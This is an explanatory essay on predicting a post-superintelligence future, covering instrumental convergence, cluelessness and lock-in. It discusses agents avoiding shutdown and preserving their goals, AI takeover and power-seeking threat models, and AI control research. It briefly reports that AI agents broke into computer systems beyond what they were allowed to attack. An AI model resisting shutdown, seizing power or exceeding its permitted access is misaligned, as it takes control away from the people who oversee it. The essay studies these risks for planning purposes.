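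- With three or more actions to choose from, it is more likely to pick one whose result is fairly certain. An action with an uncertain result is worth an average of several outcomes, and an average is seldom the best thing on offer.
- It often prefers to keep its goals. Suppose it can keep them and then choose between a and b, or change them and certainly end up with a. Of these three possible results, two require keeping its goals, so it keeps them two times in three.
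- It prefers actions that may lead to more choices later.

He found no general bias towards survival, resources, technology or better thinking. The bias towards choices that lead to more choices can even work against survival. Suppose an agent can either take a safe option that ends the game, or play Russian roulette and, if it lives, face the same choice again. Most of the possible plans begin with a round of roulette, so an agent with random goals will probably play.

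Gallow also denies that these biases make human extinction likely. A world without people might offer fewer choices, because other agents keep forcing decisions on us. And a bias can raise a probability without making it high. People asked for a number up to a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but unlikely to say either.

A defender of convergence can reply that a superintelligence would make many choices in a row. Any one long plan may be as likely as any other, but many more plans become possible after an agent has improved its technology, so improving it is a likely first step. Gallow's third bias partly supports this argument. He answers that the first step has drawbacks too, and nobody can know how much those matter to an agent whose goals are unknown. For example, if its only goal is to bring you a pint of milk as soon as possible, inventing better technology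 first would delay it.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends part of the original idea of instrumental convergence. Power is useful for most goals, but people often cannot tell which of two options gives an agent more of it. If one option provides a laboratory and the other a fleet of ships, the answer depends on whether the agent's goal calls for experiments or transport. The difficulty shrinks when an agent can get nearly absolute power, since that would include the laboratory, the ships and almost everything else. Convergence is therefore most useful for predicting the behavior of an agent with a real chance of taking control of the world, which is the case that worries people most. It is much less useful for predicting what an agent with a small budget and many rivals would do.

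### Goals that nobody drew at random

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that people often treat as one: that power would help agents achieve many different goals, that agents will therefore pursue it, and that they will pursue it so far that they permanently disempower humanity. Thorstad accepts that money would help with many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people. The argument for catastrophe works only if agents have no such scruples, or scruples too weak to stop them.

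He thinks the theorems may show that an agent already trying to disempower humanity would resist shutdown, but not that an agent would try to disempower humanity in the first place. Power in Turner and colleagues' sense is just being well placed to achieve a goal, so even an agent that wants to save the whales has reason to seek it.

Thorstad also argues that the same counting method can favor the left door. He imagines designers replacing the single off state behind that door with Dreamland, a region of nine connected states in each of which the agent does something harmless, such as counting sheep. Nine of the 12 end states are now on the left, so by the same reasoning the agent goes left three times in four. If this reasoning is right, designers have an easy way to make agents safe. But if it fails because the agent would see nine ways of counting sheep as much the same, then the number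 of states was a poor guide in the original case too, since the three states behind the right door might also be much the same to the agent.

This objection succeeds against simply counting outcomes. A defender could count only outcomes that differ in ways the agent might care about, and the outside world surely has more of those than Dreamland does. But then the defender needs to know something about the agent's goals, and the argument was meant to work without that knowledge.

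Thorstad's last objection is that agents do not get their goals at random. He values helping an old lady across the road at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two values would make him a robber, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have become one. Adding blackmail and murder to his options creates many more ways to shuffle his values, most of which favour a crime, but it makes him no more likely to commit one. Turner and colleagues concede that people who design AI systems usually try to specify good rewards.

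A small extension of the two doors shows how much this matters. Let h be the probability that training gives an agent goals under which it accepts being off. If training fails, treat its goals as random. With n end states behind the right door, the agent avoids shutdown with probability

(1 − h)·n/(n + 1)

If h is 0.9, the risk is 7.5% with three end states and just under 10% with a thousand. Adding end states soon makes hardly any difference, while raising h to 0.99 cuts the risk by nine tenths. A planner therefore learns less from the theorem than from the success rate of training. Even a low failure rate can matter, though. If developers trained 20 such agents separately and each had a 10% chance of avoiding shutdown, there would be about an 88% chance that at least one did. That chance would be lower if the agents tended to fail together.

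Tarsney's reply to the sceptics rests on a similar worry. Intelligence does not guarantee good goals, and if good goals are hard to instil, developers about to release a system should not be extremely confident that it has them. He leaves open how hard instilling them is.

### Would a superintelligence share its builders' values?

In his comment for Hanson's 1998 symposium, Bostrom hoped to predict much more than the means that minds would use to reach their goals. If people give a superintelligence their own values, and it becomes powerful enough to shape the world to fit them, someone could predict the future by listing the values that influential people are likely to hold when the first superintelligence appears, then working out what world each would lead to. Under what Bostrom called the track hypothesis, history has a few possible tracks, one for each plausible value, and once events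 are on a track they follow it to the end. He admitted that people might know the value and still be unable to describe the world it would produce. For example, it may be very hard to work out what arrangement of matter would contain the most pleasure.

The hypothesis holds only if the builders succeed in instilling their values, the superintelligence keeps them, and nobody else is strong enough to get in its way. Instrumental convergence supports the second condition, since an agent usually has reason to protect its goals. In 1998 Bostrom thought the builders would fail to instil their values only if somebody made a serious mistake. By 2012 he was more careful. He wrote that we could predict a superintelligence's goals or behaviour if its designers were competent enough to set its goals, if it inherited the goals of a copied human brain, or if it had the instrumental reasons that most agents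 share.

Builders can also disagree about which values to instil. Engineers, shareholders and a government may each want something different, and their compromise need not match any single value on Bostrom's list.

Training has produced unintended goals in simple systems. Thorstad describes a program, rewarded according to how few dry tomato plants it could see, that learned to put a bucket over its head. Another, trained to open chests with keys, learned to collect keys and ignored the chests when keys were plentiful. He thinks systems with broader training are much less prone to such mistakes. He told GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to imagine being a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give everybody tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This shows that the model could recognise the right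 answer in a conversation, but it doesn't show how the model would act during a long task.

Anthropic's experiments come closer to testing that. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues trained older Claude models and then checked how they behaved in situations unlike the training. Teaching a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas cut its own misbehaviour in a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero. Stories about AI systems behaving well also helped, as did documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow. When the researchers instead trained a model directly on cases like those in the test, its test score improved but its results on separate audits did not. A developer who looked only at the test would have wrongly concluded that the model had better values, when it had only learned to do better on that kind of case.

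Jack Lindsey, writing for the Anthropic team that studies what happens inside models, reported that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behavior only in narrow contexts.

These findings count against both the view that a model's goals are random and the view that its builders can reliably instil their values. Teaching a model to give ethical advice changed how it acted in a different setting, which would not have happened if its goals were random. Yet the same company still sees its training fail outside narrow contexts. Developers seem able to push a model's behaviour in the direction they want without being able to say how far the change will generalise. A superintelligence would also face situations further from its training than any audit has covered so far, so knowing its builders' values would be useful but far from sufficient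 for predicting its own.

During security tests in 2026, AI agents from several companies broke into outside computer systems they were not supposed to attack. This is weak evidence for instrumental convergence, because the agents' tasks already involved hacking, so breaking in was close to what people had asked for. Researchers could get better evidence by giving agents hundreds of unrelated tasks in which extra access was possible but unnecessary, and counting how often they took it.

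### When competition decides instead

All these arguments start from an agent's goals. But if many agents compete and none can control the rest, a forecaster can sometimes ignore their goals and ask which agents will spread.

Suppose that two kinds of agent copy themselves and pass on their habits. One puts everything it earns into growth and multiplies by a factor a each year. The other spends some of its income on art, or on looking after people, and multiplies by a smaller factor b. If the slower kind starts out R times as numerous, the faster kind catches up after

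t = ln R / ln(a/b)

With R = 99, a = 1.3 and b = 1.2, the faster kind catches up in about 57 years and makes up 99% of the population after another 57. The calculation doesn't depend on why it grows faster. It might want to, or it might have no goals at all, like a bacterium.

In his 1998 paper *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson applied this kind of reasoning to space colonisation. The technology and preferences of advanced civilisations are very uncertain, but the colonists at the outer edge will be descendants of those who kept moving outwards fastest. Because nothing travels faster than light, colonists further back cannot easily overtake them. Hanson used this to predict, regardless of what the first settlers wanted, how long colonists at the edge would stay in one place and how many ships they would send on.

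In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and several co-authors warned that people may lose influence even if no machine ever tries to take it from them. Economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they need people to work, pay taxes, fight and take part. As AI takes over these roles, institutions that rely less on people may outcompete the others. A government that gets most of its income from taxing data centres, for example, has less reason to fear a strike. A country could decide to keep relying on people, but it might fall behind rivals that did not.

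Selection has less effect on which goals survive when agents can plan. An agent that wants to fill the galaxy with art can see that its rivals are growing faster, copy their methods, and put off the art until it has secured its share. Selection then determines what agents do during the competition but not afterwards, and the mix of final goals may hardly change. The agents that lose are those that cannot wait, including people, who need food and shelter every day whatever their plans for the distant future.

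A planner should reason from goals when one agent, or a group that acts together, is far ahead of everybody else. That agent or group can stop rivals from copying themselves, and its goals could shape the world for a very long time if it protects them. The planner should reason from competition when selection dominates, which happens when many agents copy themselves with small differences, those differences affect how fast the agents spread, and nobody can enforce limits on them.

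It also needs time. In the example with the factors 1.3 and 1.2, the agents' original goals remain a good guide for the first couple of decades, while the slower kind is still the great majority. But software can copy itself much faster than people have children. If the faster kind doubled its numbers relative to the slower kind every month, it would catch up in less than seven months.

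## Are a few constraints enough to choose between actions?

A planner may be confident that a superintelligence will seek energy and that no signal will travel faster than light, but still not know whether to vote for a tax on data centres, because both constraints hold whether or not the tax passes. The choice depends on what the tax would change, including all its indirect effects, such as a company moving its machines abroad.

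Philosophers call this problem cluelessness, which means having no justified view on whether an action's total consequences are better or worse than an alternative's. A person can know a great deal about the future and still be clueless in this sense.

### Hitler's ancestor and the malaria nets

In *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000), the philosopher James Lenman argues against consequentialism, the view that the right act is the one with the best total consequences. He imagines a bandit in southern Germany around 100 BC who spares the life of a woman who turns out to be a distant ancestor of Adolf Hitler. Few acts have such terrible results, but nearly all acts affect who meets whom and when, and so which children people conceive. Those children then affect who else is born, without end. Lenman argues that the consequences anyone can foresee are such a small part of the total that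 they give only a weak reason to think an act is best overall.

In 2016, Hilary Greaves, a philosopher at Oxford, partly answered this question by distinguishing two kinds of cluelessness about the effects of our actions. If you help a stranger across the road, you may cause the birth of a tyrant, but you may equally cause one by walking on. These possibilities are equally plausible, so they cancel out in expectation. Greaves called this simple cluelessness and did not think it should worry anybody. Complex cluelessness is a harder problem because there are real reasons to expect both good and bad later effects, and no clear way to weigh them. For example, giving people malaria nets saves children's lives, but it may also change how fast a population grows, how rich a country becomes and how many animals its people eat, and we can't assume that these effects cancel out.

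One response is to use imprecise probabilities. An ordinary forecaster might say that a treaty has a 30% chance of lasting ten years. Someone using imprecise probabilities might say that the evidence allows any figure from 20% to 60% and favours none of them. Such a person's beliefs are represented by a set of probability functions, each of which assigns a probability to every possibility in a way that fits the evidence. An act then has a separate expected value under each function.

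One rule for choosing with such beliefs, maximality, forbids an act only if some available alternative has a higher expected value on every function in the set. In *Maximal Cluelessness* (2020), Andreas Mogensen argued that many priorities of effective altruists, who try to use evidence to do as much good as possible, are hard to reconcile with this rule because the indirect effects of their actions are so important and so obscure.

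Suppose an act has a known benefit of 1, and doing nothing is worth 0. The act also has later effects, whose expected value ranges from −5 to +5 across the functions, so the total runs from −4 to +6. Acting is better than doing nothing on some functions and worse on others, so the rule allows both. The two options are not tied, because a slightly larger benefit would break a tie, whereas raising the benefit to 1.1 here only moves the range to between −3.9 and +6.1. If the planner learns something that narrows the expected value of the later effects to between −0.5 and +0.5, the total runs from 0.5 to 1.5, and acting is better on every function.

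A constraint helps us choose between actions if it narrows enough the range of how good or bad their later effects could be. A ceiling on how much energy a civilisation can use limits that range, but leaves it far too wide to help.

A planner can also sometimes choose between two acts whose ranges of value overlap, as a commenter pointed out in *Cluelessness Critiques Week*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum in August 2026. Suppose the chance p of a good future is somewhere between 10% and 90%, and a good future is worth 10. Act A is worth 10p + 1, and act B is worth 10p. A's range is 2 to 10 and B's is 1 to 9, but A is better by exactly 1 for every value of p, because neither act changes p.

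### Possibilities nobody has listed

Anthony DiGiovanni has argued since 2025 that impartial planners are almost never so lucky. His argument starts from unawareness, which means being unable to list or describe some of the possibilities that matter to a decision. Some possibilities have not occurred to anyone. Others have, but only in outline. "Misaligned AI takes over", for instance, covers both a future in which machines turn everything within reach into paperclips and one in which they leave people 1% of it. DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, sets out the argument roughly as follows:

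1. Suppose you prefer A to B because of their consequences for everybody, at all times and places. To justify this, you need grounds for expecting that an idealised version of you, who could add up every possible consequence, would give A the higher expected value. It isn't enough that A seems sensible.
2. If your picture of the consequences is coarse enough, you have no grounds for expecting your idealised self to rate A above B, below it or equal to it. Any exact number would be arbitrary, and so would a best guess about which act is better.
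3. Everyone's picture of the total consequences is that coarse, for any two acts.
4. So nobody is justified in preferring one act to another on these grounds.

DiGiovanni concludes that impartial altruists should suspend judgement, which is different from judging that all acts are equally good.

Most of the weight falls on the third premise. DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, supports it with a worked case about AI control, which means research on keeping AI systems from doing harm even if their goals are bad. Imagine that this research makes it 2 percentage points less likely that AI systems seize power and fix their values permanently. It makes it 1 point more likely that benevolent people fix theirs, 0.1 points more likely that malevolent people do, and 0.9 points more likely that something else happens. If these four futures are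 worth 0.7, 2.0, −0.2 and 0, the research changes expected value by

−0.02 × 0.7 + 0.01 × 2.0 + 0.001 × (−0.2) + 0.009 × 0 = +0.0058

But if the future of the benevolent people is worth only 0.2, the result is −0.0122. DiGiovanni thinks the value could be that low because people might reflect less than machines before settling on their values, or cooperate less well.

The sign can also flip when the values stay the same. In another version, the research makes an AI takeover 0.2 points less likely. If all of that probability goes to benevolent people, the result is +0.0010. If most of it goes to "something else", which might include a war that keeps anyone from leaving Earth, the result is −0.0003. DiGiovanni credits Anni Leskelä with distinguishing two ways a plan can fail. It lacks outcome robustness if the outcome it aims for may not be better, and implementation robustness if it may not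 bring that outcome about or may do worse damage on the way.

DiGiovanni admits inventing the numbers, and says their arbitrariness is the point, because no evidence singles out better ones. But a range also needs a justification. Describing a world in which a safety measure backfires is much easier than showing that a reasonable person's set must include a probability function on which the measure is expected to do more harm than good. Greaves and William MacAskill, who defend planning for the distant future, wrote in 2021 that no reasonable set contains a function on which work on AI risk saves as few as 0.001 lives per $100. DiGiovanni thinks they underestimated how often such work could do harm.

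DiGiovanni argues that we cannot assume the possibilities nobody has thought of cancel out, as they do in simple cluelessness, because people do not come across ideas at random. They find the ones that interest them or that their friends discuss, so the ideas they have missed may differ systematically from those they have found. For example, someone who campaigns for the welfare of digital minds might realise that public sympathy for AI could help a hostile system gain power. This should affect what the campaigner expects of the possibilities still undiscovered, so they can no longer be assumed to balance exactly. A reader, Robi Rahman, replied that this is good news, since people can revise their estimates in the direction the new information suggests and then act. DiGiovanni answered that the information points in several directions at once and gives no way to combine them.

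Ordinary decisions involve unawareness too. A woman who takes the bus to a job interview has not thought of everything that could result. DiGiovanni answers that planning for a post-singularity future differs in degree. She knows how buses work and has taken hundreds of them, so the details she leaves out rarely change which option is best. Nobody has comparable knowledge of civilisations after a singularity, and people who try to improve the distant future keep discovering considerations that reverse their earlier conclusions.

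### Seventy-six replies

A 2026 Effective Altruism Forum competition for critiques of this argument drew 76 essays, according to *Results: Cluelessness Critiques Competition* (Aldred, 2026). The judges were Mogensen, DiGiovanni and DiGiovanni's collaborator Jesse Clifton. They awarded the ordinary prizes but withheld a special one of up to $50,000 because no essay had changed their minds significantly. Two of the three had helped develop the case for cluelessness from unawareness, so their verdict is not an independent test of it.

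Elliott Thornley, who came first, showed that combining acts can break the deadlock. Suppose you have no idea whether some claim X is true, so your probabilities for it run from below 1% to above 99%. You can save 100 people if X is true, save 100 people if X is false, or save one person for certain. Neither gamble beats the certain option on every function. But you could also toss a fair coin to choose between the gambles. If X has probability p, the expected number of people saved is

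½ × 100p + ½ × 100(1 − p) = 50

whatever p is. The coin toss therefore beats saving one person on every function, and at least one impartial preference is justified.

Under standard assumptions, if an act is not best on any function in the set, some lottery over other acts beats it on all of them. Thornley concluded that people should choose an act that is uniquely best on at least one function. One judge found the argument neat but thought that being best on one function gives an act very little support. Staying at a fairly responsible AI company might be best on one function and terrible on another, where the best act is to leave and campaign for a pause. Thornley's rule can exclude some half-measures, but it permits both of these acts, and planners most need help with this kind of choice.

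The philosopher Adam Elga used a similar case in 2010 to argue against imprecise probabilities altogether. One bet loses you $10 if X is true and wins you $15 if it is false. A second bet does the reverse. Together they guarantee a profit of $5, but someone whose probabilities for X run from 10% to 80% may refuse each bet when it is offered. A defender of imprecise probabilities can reply that this person should consider both bets together, since taking both beats refusing both at every probability in that range. This reply works only if the person knows which other choices are coming.

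Magnus Vinding (2026), in *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification*, which shared second place, objected that under the maximality rule a single function can block a preference that holds on all the others. He proposed measuring how strong the case is for one act over another. One of his measures divides the difference between the midpoints of the two acts' ranges by the sum of their half-widths. In the earlier example, acting has a midpoint of 1 and a half-width of 5, and doing nothing is 0 on every function, so acting scores 1/5, or 0.2. If the range of later effects narrows to ±0.5, acting scores 2. A planner could treat the first score as weak support for acting and the second as strong support.

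Clifton pointed out that, on this measure, adding the same background events to both acts can reverse their ranking. Suppose that four functions give A the values 1, −1, −1 and −1, and give B the values 0, 0, 0 and −2. A's range is −1 to 1 and B's is −2 to 0, so A ranks higher. If background events with values −1, −1, 1 and 1 are added to both, A's range becomes −2 to 0 and B's becomes −1 to 1, so B ranks higher. Vinding thinks this may be acceptable, because people care about how things turn out in total. But it means planners can't ignore whatever their choice does not affect, and being able to do so is one of the few advantages they have.

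DiGiovanni mainly objects that the ends of the range are too vague. If the later effects in the first example run from −8 to +5 instead of −5 to +5, the midpoint of the total drops from 1 to −0.5 and the recommendation changes. Vinding replies that some strategies have much better arguments behind them than others, so large and uncertain side effects should weaken but not eliminate the case for them.

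An essay on "bottom-up bracketing", which also came second, proposes that people set aside the effects they are clueless about. They would consider whether an act is better or worse for each individual, and count only the clear answers. For example, a malaria net is clearly better for a child it would save, but its effect on a possible person in the year 5000 is unclear, so only the child would count. A judge who liked the method still doubted that it would guide action, since an act may be clearly good for some people in the far future and clearly bad for others. Even if the method works, it mostly justifies acts by their near-term effects, so few of the reasons it gives a planner would concern the world after the singularity.

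In *Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness*, the philosopher Richard Chappell (2026) grants that it is often extremely hard to tell which act is best, but denies that this makes every judgement unreasonable. He is less confident that all of DiGiovanni's premises are true than that starting a nuclear war would be worse than not starting one, so he rejects the argument, as most philosophers reject arguments that the external world may not exist. He also suggests a general principle that acts whose visible effects are good are more likely than not to have good effects in the long run.

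A commenter asked why anyone should trust Richard Chappell over an imagined "Anti-Richard", who thinks a nuclear war would be good overall because the survivors would be wiser and more peaceful. Chappell answered that no procedure can settle this, and that people have to look at the claims and judge. DiGiovanni's summary gives a more specific reply to such appeals, which is that people infer that one act has better total consequences from their beliefs about those consequences, rather than perceiving it as they would perceive a table, so the judgement is only as good as those beliefs.

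Chappell's principle looks more plausible for the recent past than for a singularity. Most things that made people healthier and richer over the last two centuries also helped their descendants. Cheaper computing also looked good on nearly every visible measure, but it made possible the superintelligence that many people in this debate fear.

### Where the clear cases stop

*The Train to Arbitraryland* (Jim Buhler, 2026) starts with a button that is certain to make humanity vanish, which most people would easily prefer not to press. It then makes the choice more realistic one step at a time. The next case is stopping a superintelligence from trying to kill everyone. Even this could backfire, because people who survived an attack might be better prepared for the next one, much as putting out every small fire can make a forest burn worse later. This risk seems too small to matter when the attacker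 would almost certainly succeed. It matters more when the attacker is a group of bioengineers, and more again when the act is persuading a government to spend more on nuclear safety, which might also alarm a rival or draw attention away from AI.

Buhler's fictional guide stops ranking acts somewhere before the first realistic choice but cannot say exactly where. DiGiovanni agrees that people with much more evidence and better theories might be able to rank some acts. So the two sides disagree about where certain real choices fall on a scale from those we can rank to those we can't, and more knowledge can move a choice along it. For example, learning how a rival government responds to new safety rules would make one way those rules could backfire seem more or less likely.

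Ben West (2026) gives a further reason to think so in *Unawareness as a computational constraint*. When somebody shows him an argument he had missed, he often finds that he already knew all the relevant facts but had never put them together. His estimates were only what a reasoner with limited computation had reached so far. If unawareness is often like this, thinking can reduce it, as it did in the case of copying quantum states. But people cannot check their thinking about an act's total effects on the far future the way a logical inductor checks its own, because no question about those effects has been settled.

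### Too few possibilities or too many

Economists have studied a closely related problem, which they call missing data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (Dominitz and Manski, 2025) begins with the state space, the list of possible states of the world that a decision maker considers. An act is dominated if some other act does at least as well in every state on the list and better in at least one. Nearly everyone agrees that people should drop dominated acts, but which acts are dominated depends on which states are on the list.

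Suppose a government is choosing between strict licences for AI companies and a voluntary code. If the companies stay in the country, the licences are worth 5 and the code 2. If they move abroad, the licences are worth −3 and the code 1. A planner who never thinks of the companies moving will find the code dominated and discard it, perhaps disastrously. But if the companies cannot move, because no other country has enough chips, a planner who still counts moving as a possibility will fail to discard the code when it is in fact dominated. A planner can therefore wrongly reject an act by overlooking a possible outcome, or wrongly keep one by including an impossible outcome.

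Dominitz and Manski call the first fault "incredible certitude" and the second nihilism. The confident forecasts of Kurzweil's followers are examples of incredible certitude. DiGiovanni's critics in effect accuse him of nihilism, and he replies that his long list is realistic.

A modest assumption can make a large difference to what can be learned from a poll. Dominitz and Manski discuss an election survey that fewer than 1.4% of the people contacted answered. If those who did not answer had the same preferences as those who did, 54.4% of voters favoured Donald Trump. With no assumption about them, and a response rate of 1.4%, his support could have been anywhere from 0.8% to 99.4%. Interviewing more people at the same response rate would not narrow that range. But if evidence from earlier elections showed that the two groups never differ by more than 4 percentage points, his support would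 lie between 50.5% and 58.3%, which would put him ahead.

A planner has no data from after the singularity, so any conclusion about that world depends entirely on assumptions about how far it can differ from the parts of the present that people can study. A strong assumption, such as that people will go on owning the machines, narrows the range of possible outcomes, but few people should trust the result. Manski calls this trade-off between strength and credibility the law of decreasing credibility. A constraint is therefore useful only if it is weak enough to be believable and still rules something out.

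Even with a good list, reasonable rules for choosing can lead to different actions. If the act whose value lies between −4 and +6 could actually turn out as badly or as well as those figures, a planner who wants the least bad worst case will do nothing, since 0 is better than −4. A planner who wants to minimise regret compares how much worse each choice could turn out than the alternative. Acting could turn out 4 worse than doing nothing, and doing nothing 6 worse than acting, so this planner acts. Decision theory does not establish which planner is right.

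Dominitz and Manski think the ability to draw up a realistic list of possibilities is a large part of intelligence. On this view, a superintelligence would choose better than people mainly because it would leave out fewer real possibilities and include fewer unrealistic ones, and less because it calculates faster. They see no sign that current machine-learning methods will outdo people at this, because those methods usually assume that missing data resemble the data at hand. AI's recent successes in mathematics don't test their claim, since all the assumptions in a mathematical problem are given at the start.

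### How long an effect can last

An act matters after the singularity only if its effects last that long, and most effects fade. In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (2023), Christian Tarsney models an attempt to put the world into a better state, such as one in which civilisation survives this century. Later events can cancel the difference. Another disaster might destroy the civilisation that somebody saved, or a new one might arise where the old one died out. If such events arrive at a constant yearly rate r, the chance that the difference remains after t years is e^(−rt), and it lasts on average

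∫ e^(−rt) dt = 1/r years,

where the integral runs from now to the infinite future. At a rate of 1% a year, that is 100 years. At 0.01%, it is 10,000.

Small rates matter even more if civilisation spreads through space. If value grows as t³, like the volume that ships can reach, the total is proportional to 1/r⁴, so halving r multiplies the value of the act by 16.

Nobody knows r, and the expected duration depends heavily on the lowest values of r that people take seriously. Suppose there is a 90% chance that r is 1% and a 10% chance that it is 0.01%. The expected duration is 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 10,000 = 1,090 years, and the less likely case contributes 92% of it. Tarsney found that planning for the distant future does well if people simply maximise expected value, but that on some views of the world this result depends on tiny probabilities of enormous benefits.

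His model measures how long a difference lasts and assumes that people know it is a good one. If they don't know, a longer-lasting difference could do more good or more harm. Suppose an act has a known benefit of 1 and might also do up to 0.05 of good or harm every year for as long as its effects last. If the effects end at a rate of 10% a year, the later effects come to at most 0.05/0.1 = 0.5 either way, and the act is clearly worthwhile. At 1% a year they could reach 5 either way, and the planner again can't tell whether the act would do more good than harm. So when effects last longer, people can influence the distant future more, but it is harder for them to know whether they are improving it.

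### Could anyone fix the future for good?

Past regimes changed or ended when rulers died and their heirs wanted other things, subjects rebelled, or neighbours invaded. In a 2022 report, *AGI and Lock-In*, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued that advanced AI could remove most of these causes of change. The result would be lock-in, a lasting state of affairs that is very hard to change.

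Their case begins with memory. A digital system can store a detailed account of its values and check many copies against one another. If each copy of a bit has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping between checks, independently of the others, a majority vote among three copies goes wrong with a probability of about

3 × (10⁻⁶)² = 3 × 10⁻¹²

and more copies make errors rarer still. Because a written text can change its meaning over the centuries, an institution could also store the minds that understand it, and restart an original from time to time to see whether its successors have drifted. AI workers and soldiers who share the institution's goals would have no reason to rebel and need not grow old. Finnveden and his co-authors concluded that if most of the world's economic and military powers set up such an institution and let it defend itself, it could pursue its aims for millions of years,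 and perhaps trillions. They were describing what would be feasible, and did not predict that anybody would do it.

Several steps are doubtful. The founders would have to give AI systems the values they intended, and developers still cannot tell how far the training generalises. Perfect copying would preserve any mistakes too. A restarted mind might have no settled opinion about something its makers never imagined, so keeping its values constant would not determine its decisions. The powers would have to agree before any rival grew strong enough to refuse. An institution spread across many stars could not quickly correct a distant colony that diverged, although it could send loyal guardians with the first ships.

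If lock-in comes soon, the effect of a present act has to survive only until then. At a cancellation rate of 5% a year, an effect has a 61% chance of lasting the ten years to a lock-in in 2036, but only about a one in 22,000 chance of lasting until a lock-in 200 years away. This is the best reason to think that people alive now could have an unusually lasting influence.

DiGiovanni replies that nobody can steer such an event precisely enough, or compare the possible results in enough detail, to know that their influence would be good. He gives much the same answer to people who want to keep options open or wait for better advice. For some pairs of futures this seems too pessimistic. Most people would prefer a lasting democracy to a lasting tyranny that tortures its subjects, even without knowing what either would do with distant galaxies. But it is harder to know whether a particular law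 or research project makes the tyranny less likely, and preferring the democracy doesn't settle that.

### Whose plans are at risk?

The unawareness argument concerns people who want to give equal weight to every consequence for everyone, however distant. DiGiovanni points out that it does not apply to other values, such as honesty and compassion, so someone can still refuse to lie about an AI system's safety. But a rule against lying applies whatever comes after the singularity, so following it does not count as useful planning.

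Concern for people who will live through the transition is different, because some of those effects will happen to them. A woman may want her children to survive the arrival of superintelligence and have enough to live on. Unlike an impartial altruist who works to prevent human extinction, she doesn't have to consider whether machines, or civilisations elsewhere in the universe, would make better use of the galaxy. Her children's deaths would be bad by her standards whatever happened to the galaxy afterwards, so much of the doubt about which outcome is better disappears.

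She may still be wrong about how to achieve it. A strict safety law might drive research to a country with no rules. But that could happen within a few years, and she can look for evidence, such as how companies responded to earlier laws. If she worries about her children's income, she can act on Restrepo's warning about wages by helping them own some compute.

Caring about fewer people may not narrow the range enough. If a superintelligence causes centuries' worth of change within her children's lifetimes, she may care about effects that she cannot describe. Unlike the impartial altruist, though, she can leave out the millions of years after that.

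## Can the planning be left to more capable minds?

Anyone who cannot work out which of two acts is better might prefer to leave the question to a superintelligence. The argument for waiting goes like this:

1. A superintelligence will either be trustworthy or not.
2. If it is trustworthy, it will plan for the world after the singularity far better than people can today.
3. If it is not, it will take control, and people's plans will not matter.
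4. So the only thing worth working on now is making it trustworthy.

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, reject this argument as a general rule but accept it for some problems. Even the argument's conclusion assumes that the unpredictability thesis is false, since trying to make a superintelligence trustworthy is itself useful planning.

Plans can be useful even against an untrustworthy superintelligence, because whether it can take control depends partly on what people did beforehand, such as keeping it away from weapons or making sure they could cut its power. There may also be several superintelligences, and people could work with the trustworthy ones against the others. Planning can matter even if a superintelligence is trustworthy, since "trustworthy" doesn't specify whom it serves. A dictator could trust one that faithfully obeyed orders, but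 everyone else would have had good reason to plan for it.

The claim about a trustworthy superintelligence leaves out timing. However well the superintelligence plans, it can't help with a problem that people had to solve before it existed.

### What comes too early, and what can wait

One such problem is that people may try to seize power. While AI is improving quickly, a group could use systems well short of superintelligence to take over a country or an AI company. A later superintelligence might be able to restore the balance of power, but it would take orders from the group that had taken over. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this danger to arrive before that of AI seizing power for itself, because a takeover is easier with help from people who already have some power. They suggest deciding in advance what an AI should do if, for example, a president gives it an order that may be unconstitutional.

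Other problems arise late, but the opportunity to deal with them comes early. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the United States and China agreeing that whichever of them builds superintelligence first will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. Suppose that each country values a share s of the world's power and resources at √s, so that the first tenth matters much more to it than the last. Suppose also that the United States has an 80% chance of winning the race and China has 20%. Without a deal, the winner takes everything and the expected values are 0.8 and 0.2. If they agree to split everything 80 to 20, the values are

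√0.8 ≈ 0.89 for the United States and √0.2 ≈ 0.45 for China

so both do better by signing. Once the United States has won, however, it can have 1 by keeping everything or 0.89 by sharing, and it no longer has a selfish reason to sign. It would have the same reason to break a deal it had already signed. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that making such a promise credible is very hard, and suggest that AI might help.

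Some opportunities to set rules are closing on a known schedule. Countries are now setting norms for autonomous weapons, and in 2025 MacAskill and Moorhouse expected major new agreements on outer space by around 2027. The last big space treaty stayed effectively unchanged for nearly 60 years. MacAskill and Moorhouse propose an agreement that nobody will send settlement probes beyond the Solar System without wide approval, at least for a while. It has to be made before the first launch, and it would give people time to think about the matter with superintelligent help.

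Machine-learning researchers can influence AI companies by refusing to work for irresponsible ones, but they will lose most of that influence when AI can do their jobs. By September 2026, Claude was writing over 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's codebase, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI*. Writing code is only part of research, so researchers still have some influence.

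People also take time to learn and decide, even with an adviser that answers at once. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the twentieth century happening ten times as fast, with the Cuban missile crisis over in 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the actual crisis, later wrote that he and his colleagues would probably have chosen a much riskier course if they had had to decide within 24 hours. Treaties can take years to negotiate, and politicians and company heads usually stay in their posts for years. The people who will be in charge when superintelligence arrives may therefore already have their jobs.

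Some work, such as drug discovery, can wait for more capable AI. Suppose a team spends five years testing molecules by hand, and then AI arrives that does this work 100 times as fast. The AI could repeat all five years' work in about 18 days, so apart from any drugs it finds in the meantime, the team has gained less than three weeks. MacAskill and Moorhouse would also put off most work on nanotechnology and on technologies for changing what people want, which they expect to arrive late, but they would like a few people to become experts in these fields now.

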